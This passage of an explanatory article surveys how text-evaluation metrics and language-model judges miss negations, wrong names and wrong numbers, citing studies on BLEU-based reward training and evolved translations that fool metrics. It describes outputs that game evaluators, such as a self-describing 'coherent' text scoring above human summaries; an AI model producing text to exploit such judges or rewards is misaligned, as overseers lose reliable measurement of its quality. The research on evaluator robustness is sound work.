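(The paper's introduction gives 75.6 per cent for the larger reward model.) BLEU's agreement with users depended on the quality of the reference. It agreed with them more than 72 per cent of the time with a single reference from a strong model, but only 60.9 per cent of the time with one from a very small model, less often than choosing the longer answer did.

In one example, the user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The preferred answer scored 0.18 and the other 0.10. Chang and colleagues showed that the n-grams responsible for the difference included the headings for the two languages and the correct figure, 6.1 billion.

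They then trained a model using BLEU as the reward. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The table shows average results on four instruction-following tests, graded by another language model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
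| Imitating the reference answers | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as the reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU nearly matched the reward model for the larger Qwen model and slightly outperformed it for Llama. Random rewards helped little or not at all, so the improvement came from BLEU. Computing rewards with BLEU was also up to 48 times faster than with the smaller reward model.

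Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model, without knowing which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 per cent of cases, and the other in 52.5 per cent. The BLEU-trained model also scored higher than the other trained versions on an automatic fact-checking metric for two of three sets of questions, and about the same as the reward-model version on the third.

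The scores could have produced these results even if they miss small errors, because the answers in a pair usually differed in many ways at once. One might be in the wrong language, ignore half of the request or get several facts wrong. Such an answer will usually share fewer n-grams with a good reference. None of these tests compared two answers that differed only in a "not" or a number. BLEU also disagreed with the users on about one pair in four, and the users had only said which answer they preferred, so they may not have checked the answers for errors.

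Training then averages over many such comparisons. With eight answers to each of 5,000 prompts, the model learned from 40,000 scored answers. A reward that is often wrong can still improve a model if it is right more often than not and its mistakes don't all push in the same direction.

Within a group of eight answers, however, a wrong answer can get a larger reward than a correct one. If the model wrote both the reversed kidney warning, which scores 0.858, and the correct paraphrase, which scores 0.541, it would get the larger reward for telling the patient to take the drug.

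## Do more references or newer metrics catch these errors?

BLEU scores the correct paraphrase of the kidney warning below the version that reverses its meaning because it compares both with a single human wording. Remedies include collecting more human wordings, changing how the metric compares words, and no longer counting matching words at all.

### More references

BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of the references. Suppose a second translator wrote "should not take this medicine" where the first wrote "should avoid this medicine", and the rest of their sentences were identical. The BLEU scores change like this:

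| Candidate | Advice to the patient | One reference | Two references |
|---|---|---|---|
| "should not take" | same | 0.814 | 1.000 |
| "should not avoid" | reversed | 0.866 | 0.917 |
| "should take" | reversed | 0.858 | 0.913 |
| "illness", "drug" and "amounts" | same | 0.541 | 0.541 |

With two references, "should not take" correctly gets the top score, but the scores of both reversed warnings also rise. All the words in "should not avoid" now match, because "not" appears in one reference and "avoid" in the other, even though the candidate means the opposite of both references. The last candidate's score doesn't rise because neither reference contains "illness", "drug" or "amounts".

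ROUGE can't mix references in this way because it uses only the best-matching one. Adding the second reference still raises the ROUGE-1 F1 of the "should take" version from 0.95 to 0.976, because that version contains every word of the second reference except "not".

Even ten references leave some large errors undetected. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took 100 news articles, each with an original summary and ten others as references. They cut more and more words from the end of the original summaries, which removed facts, and a metric failed if its average score did not keep falling. ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L both failed.

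BERTScore's F-measure also failed, because its precision rose as the cuts grew. He et al. suspect that summaries of the same article are most alike at the beginning, so cutting the end leaves the part that matches best. The same probably happened with ROUGE.

### Synonyms and rare words

METEOR's synonym matching can score the correct paraphrase of the kidney warning higher than the "should take" version, provided its database lists all three pairs of words. But it only adds matches. An unmatched word, such as an added "not", lowers the score by as much as it would without synonym matching, so the "should not avoid" version still scores 0.995.

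CIDEr, the image-caption metric that did best on antonyms and wrong nouns in the earlier tests, changes how much an error lowers the score. Like Babych and Hartley's version of BLEU, it uses tf.idf weights, so an n-gram counts for more if it occurs in the captions of few images. A caption's score is the cosine similarity between its list of weights and a reference's list, averaged over the references and over n-gram lengths of one to four words.

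Suppose the reference is "A man rides a motorcycle" and the candidate is "A man rides a bicycle". Of 1,000 photographs, all have "a" in their captions, 200 have "man", 50 have "rides", and "motorcycle" and "bicycle" have 20 each. The weights are the logarithms of 1,000 divided by these numbers, so "a" gets zero, "man" 1.61, "rides" 3.00 and each vehicle 3.91. For single words, the similarity is

(1.61² + 3.00²) / (1.61² + 3.00² + 3.91²) = 0.43

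The same candidate scores 0.80 on ROUGE-1. CIDEr also averages over references, so a word found in only one of five earns little credit, and it is harder to score well by combining fragments of different captions.

A correct but equally rare synonym, such as "motorbike", would lower the score as much as "bicycle". The word "not" would get a high weight in captions because people rarely write it there, unlike in news texts.

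### Learned metrics

BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. It pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. COMET turns the source, the translation and the reference into vectors and passes them to a network trained to predict human ratings.

Similarity between vectors is a matter of degree, so a good synonym lowers the score only slightly, but a wrong word can do the same. Suppose "take" and "avoid", which fit the same kinds of sentence, have a similarity of 0.85, and each of the three pairs of synonyms in the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.95. If all the other words match perfectly, the reversed warning scores (19 + 0.85)/20 and the paraphrase scores (17 + 3 × 0.95)/20. Both equal 0.9925, so the metric is fairer to the paraphrase than BLEU is but still doesn't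 distinguish it from the reversed warning.

Names are a particular problem because, as Jon and Bojar (2024) explain in *GAATME*, rare words and names often have similar vectors. A language model's training data contains few examples of any one surname, and most surnames appear in similar contexts, so their vectors may be close together. Numbers can cause the same problem, since "40 mg" and "60 mg" appear in much the same contexts.

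#### Negation and word order in 2022

Koch and colleagues also tested five learned metrics on negated news articles. NUBIA's average score was 0.65 and BLEURT's was 0.77. The other three averaged between 0.81 and 0.86, no better than BLEU. BERTScore stayed in that range even when it weighted rare words more heavily. Koch and colleagues concluded that no metric handled negation properly.

The results for word order were more mixed. Putting all the words in random order lowered BLEU's score almost to zero, but NUBIA and BLEURT stayed above 0.4. Mark-Evaluate was the most sensitive, falling to 0.01.

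The negation program was experimental, and in a long news sentence it may have negated only one clause. He et al. also tested negation and did not list it as a blind spot, but their test, like the minimal-pair tests, counted any drop in score as a pass.

#### Critical errors in translation

Alves, Rei and colleagues (2022), in *Robust MT evaluation with Sentence-level Multilingual Augmentation*, set a harder test with 632 examples. Each example paired a correct machine translation, worded differently from the reference, with a copy of the reference that had one error planted in it, such as a wrong name, a wrong number or a reversed meaning.

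BLEU and most of the older metrics usually scored the bad version higher. BLEURT and the 2020 version of COMET did better on reversed meanings and on added or missing content, but still did poorly on names and numbers. Metrics entered in the 2022 WMT competition did much better on every kind of error, although they were still weakest on numbers.

Metrics that compared the translation with the source, without using the reference, did best, and one was almost perfect. In Karpinska and colleagues' earlier test, a version of COMET without references had done little better than chance on wrong numbers. Part of the difference arises because the bad translation in the later test was nearly a copy of the reference, which caused errors only in metrics that used the reference.

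#### Translations evolved to fool a metric

Jon and Bojar searched for bad translations that still score highly. They began with machine translations from Czech into English, then repeatedly spliced them together, changed words at random and kept the versions that scored best on one metric. In some runs they also rewarded low scores on other metrics, to push the search towards mistakes. They read 50 results from each run and counted those that scored higher than the original translation despite a serious new error.

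| Metric under attack | Search for a high score only | Search also for low scores elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 70% | 98% |
| BLEURT | 78% | 76% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 22% | 78% |
| COMET, 2022 version | 26% | 38% |
| UniTE | 22% | 44% |
| COMETKiwi, which uses no reference | 20% | 30% |

In one result, "Prince William, Duke of Cambridge" became "Prince Pippo, Duke of Goldwyn", and Prince George became Prince Alexander. Despite the three wrong names, the score from the 2022 version of COMET rose from 0.77 to 0.84, possibly because the new sentence was less clumsy than the original.

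No translation system searches for mistakes this way, so the percentages don't predict how often the metrics fail in ordinary use. They do show that the newer metrics were harder to fool than BLEU, though BLEURT, also a learned metric, was no harder to fool than BLEU.

#### Learned metrics in 2026

Researchers in 2026 still use learned metrics to measure general quality. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of whether language models preserve negation when they translate, uses COMET only for general quality and a language model to check the negation. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), on errors in manuals for farm machinery, notes that even a strong metric that works without references missed antonyms and deleted negations in an adversarial test. xCOMET, a later metric in the COMET family, marks the words it classifies as errors and grades their severity, so a reader can at least check them.

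BERTScore can also give a wrong answer about the same score as a typical one. *Pass or Fail?* (2026) used it to grade language models' answers to Greek school examinations, and a completely wrong mathematics answer scored 0.70. The models' average scores all fell between 0.64 and 0.71.

On Li and colleagues' pairs of X-ray reports, *Beyond Scalar Scores* tested whether any single threshold could separate serious errors from harmless changes. At the threshold that gave the best balance, BERTScore classified 24 per cent of each group correctly and BLEU 19 per cent. Both are far below the 50 per cent expected from a coin, because the reports with serious errors mostly scored higher. (Some of that is due to the extra matching text in those pairs.)

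### Language models as judges

A language model can also read the reference and the candidate and list the errors, much as an MQM annotator does. An early metric of this kind, UniEval (2022), could be fooled. It asks a trained model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a summary is coherent. He et al. replaced the summary with a statement that it was coherent, consistent and relevant. This text contained no news, yet it scored 0.905, compared with 0.864 for human summaries. The ROUGE-L score correctly fell, from 0.286 to 0.126.

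Later models follow instructions much better, but they were not immediately reliable judges. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 test with 2,400 damaged answers, in which language-model judges missed more than half of the drops in quality. Judges with a reference answer did better.

#### Detection and false alarms

The X-ray pairs allow a direct comparison of errors caught and false alarms. In *Beyond Scalar Scores*, a judge either found and graded the differences in one step or found them first and then graded each separately. The table gives the percentage of 200 reports of each kind that the judge classified correctly.

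| Judge | Serious errors, one step | Harmless changes, one step | Serious errors, two steps | Harmless changes, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5 | 42.5 | 95.0 | 69.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5 | 84.0 | 98.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0 | 57.5 | 65.0 | 79.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 96.5 | 8.0 | 95.5 | 9.0 |

When grading in one step, all four judges caught over 90 per cent of the serious errors, but most also treated many harmless changes as serious. Grading separately helped GPT-5.1 but made Claude worse. Training the small model on 4,000 artificial pairs raised its accuracy to 70.5 per cent on harmless changes but lowered it to 78.5 per cent on serious errors.

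False alarms matter more when serious errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports contain a serious error and the other 900 differ harmlessly from their references. At the one-step rates, GPT-5.1 would flag about 616 reports, of which 16 per cent would contain a serious error. Claude would flag about 236, of which 39 per cent would contain one. A hospital could use either model to narrow down which reports a radiologist rereads, but not to reject reports automatically.

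A judge's instructions affect how many errors it misses and how many false alarms it raises. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) has a judge look for reversed negations, wrong names and wrong numbers, and tells it to report no error if it is uncertain. That should reduce false alarms but increase missed errors. Judges can also use several references without adding up matches from all of them. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) gives judges three English translations of a Pali passage and has them decide whether a fourth is a valid variation or would mislead a reader.

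#### One added "not" in a long text

Models that judge a text with a single score can dilute an error, as BLEU does. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) changed one sentence in a Wikipedia text by adding a "not", swapping a name, or exchanging "and" and "or". Seven models then rated the changed text's similarity to the original from 0 to 100.

All seven models deducted the most for the "not" and the least for swapping "and" and "or", but the size of the deductions varied widely. For a single sentence compared with its negation, the average score ranged from 18 for GPT-4o and Gemma 4 to 52 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When one sentence was negated in a text of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99 per cent of the pairs a score of at least 90, while GPT-4o did so for 16 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol is the newer model, so newer judges aren't necessarily stricter.

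The models gave these scores partly because they had to rate similarity, and two texts that differ in one "not" are very similar. When Aksoy and colleagues gave Gemma a scale based on whether the texts were equivalent, its average score for negated texts fell from 81 to 64. A developer who wants to find reversed advice should therefore ask the model whether the advice is the same. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* similarly asks the judge only whether the main clause is affirmative or negative.

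Wrong numbers remain difficult to detect. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) had GPT-5.2 plant one false detail in each of 239 answers about meetings. The automatic judge detected 219 of the errors (91.6 per cent). It caught only 44 of the 56 wrong numbers (78.6 per cent), compared with 175 of the 183 other errors (95.6 per cent). A changed digit leaves the rest of a well-written answer intact, so it still looks good as a whole.

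#### Agreement with experts

Some judges agree with experts nearly as well as experts agree with each other. Ellis and colleagues built one to grade how much the errors in a transcription would mislead a clinician, and it matched the reference grades 90 per cent of the time. For seriously misleading transcriptions, its F1 was 84.6 per cent, between the two clinicians' 91.7 and 69.6 per cent. BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR had separated harmless errors from serious ones poorly on the same consultations.

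Other medical results are worse. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found judges unreliable at detecting invented facts in clinical summaries, and in some cases their scores matched experts' ratings less closely than BERTScore did. It also warns that a judge may miss a related model's errors because both have the same weaknesses. He and colleagues had found a similar bias in older metrics based on language models, which gave higher scores to text from the model they were built on.

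### Checking facts one at a time

Another approach divides a text into separate claims. The kidney warning contains two: patients with severe kidney disease should avoid the medicine, and small doses can raise blood pressure to dangerous levels. If the candidate says "take", its first claim contradicts the reference and its second agrees, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The correct paraphrase scores 1, so this method ranks the two texts correctly, with a much larger gap than an overlap metric would give.

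RAGAS, a widely used set of evaluation tools, scores factual correctness this way. Gharsallah and colleagues took 100 answers to search questions and wrote five versions of each, from a correct paraphrase to one with most of the facts wrong. A perfect checker's scores would have a rank correlation of −1 with the level of error. RAGAS reached −0.95, and a cheaper version with an open model reached −0.94 or −0.96. Six open models acting as judges ranged from −0.70 to −0.86. The judges were fairly small models from 2025 or earlier. The errors also accumulated from level to level, so the results are weaker evidence about a single wrong word in a good answer.

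Two other tests come closer to that. *MemWM* (2026) altered descriptions of simulated rooms, experiments and shops. When objects, places or other named things were swapped, an F1 score based on shared words still averaged 0.925. A score comparing the stated facts fell to 0.151, but stayed at 1 for harmless rewording. *Beyond Questions* (2026) gave a checker facts from Wikipedia, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object. The checker accepted 91.5 per cent of the correct facts and only 2.2 per cent of those whose object had been taken from another subject. In both tests the facts already had a fixed form, which facts in ordinary prose lack.

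Extracting facts from prose can introduce more error than the metric is supposed to detect. Aksoy and colleagues had Gemma turn each text into three-part facts and counted exact matches. Two copies of the same text averaged 58 out of 100, because Gemma could word the same fact differently for each copy, such as by extracting "the half-built sloop" from one and "Stork", the ship's name, from the other. An altered text scored higher than an identical one of the same length in 37 to 41 per cent of comparisons. RAGAS avoids much of this problem by checking whether a claim from one text follows from the other, instead of requiring the same words.

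Checkers of this kind also produce false alarms. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found that these checkers' scores changed when a language model reworded or simplified summaries without changing the facts. Averaging also still makes a single error look small. In a discharge letter with 40 claims, F1 is still 0.975 when one instruction is reversed, so the list of contradicted claims is more useful than the score.

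#### Asking questions about a translation

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a program to help English speakers judge a translation they can't read. The program writes questions about the English source, translates the translation back into English, and answers each question from both English texts. For the kidney warning, one question might be whether patients with severe kidney disease should take the medicine. The answer would be "no" from the source but "yes" from the back-translation.

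The program then compares the answers by word overlap. This comparison works better here than on whole sentences because a one-word answer has no other matching words to hide the error. In tests with planted errors, the average F1 was 0.815 for misspellings and 0.496 for altered meanings.

Real translation errors were much harder to separate by severity. On medical translations marked by professionals, Ki and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.736 where the worst error was neutral and 0.688 where it was critical. The best version's scores had a correlation of 0.265 with the professionals' scores. A question can only reveal an error if it is about the affected detail, and the program generated about 3.4 questions per translation.

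Ki and colleagues also simulated the decision to accept or reject a translation. AskQE agreed with the professionals' markings 75.75 per cent of the time, compared with 61 to 64 per cent for xCOMET. But a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only when more than five answers conflicted, reached 74.19 per cent. Because there were so few questions per translation, that rule probably accepted most translations, so accepting nearly everything may have been almost as accurate as using AskQE.
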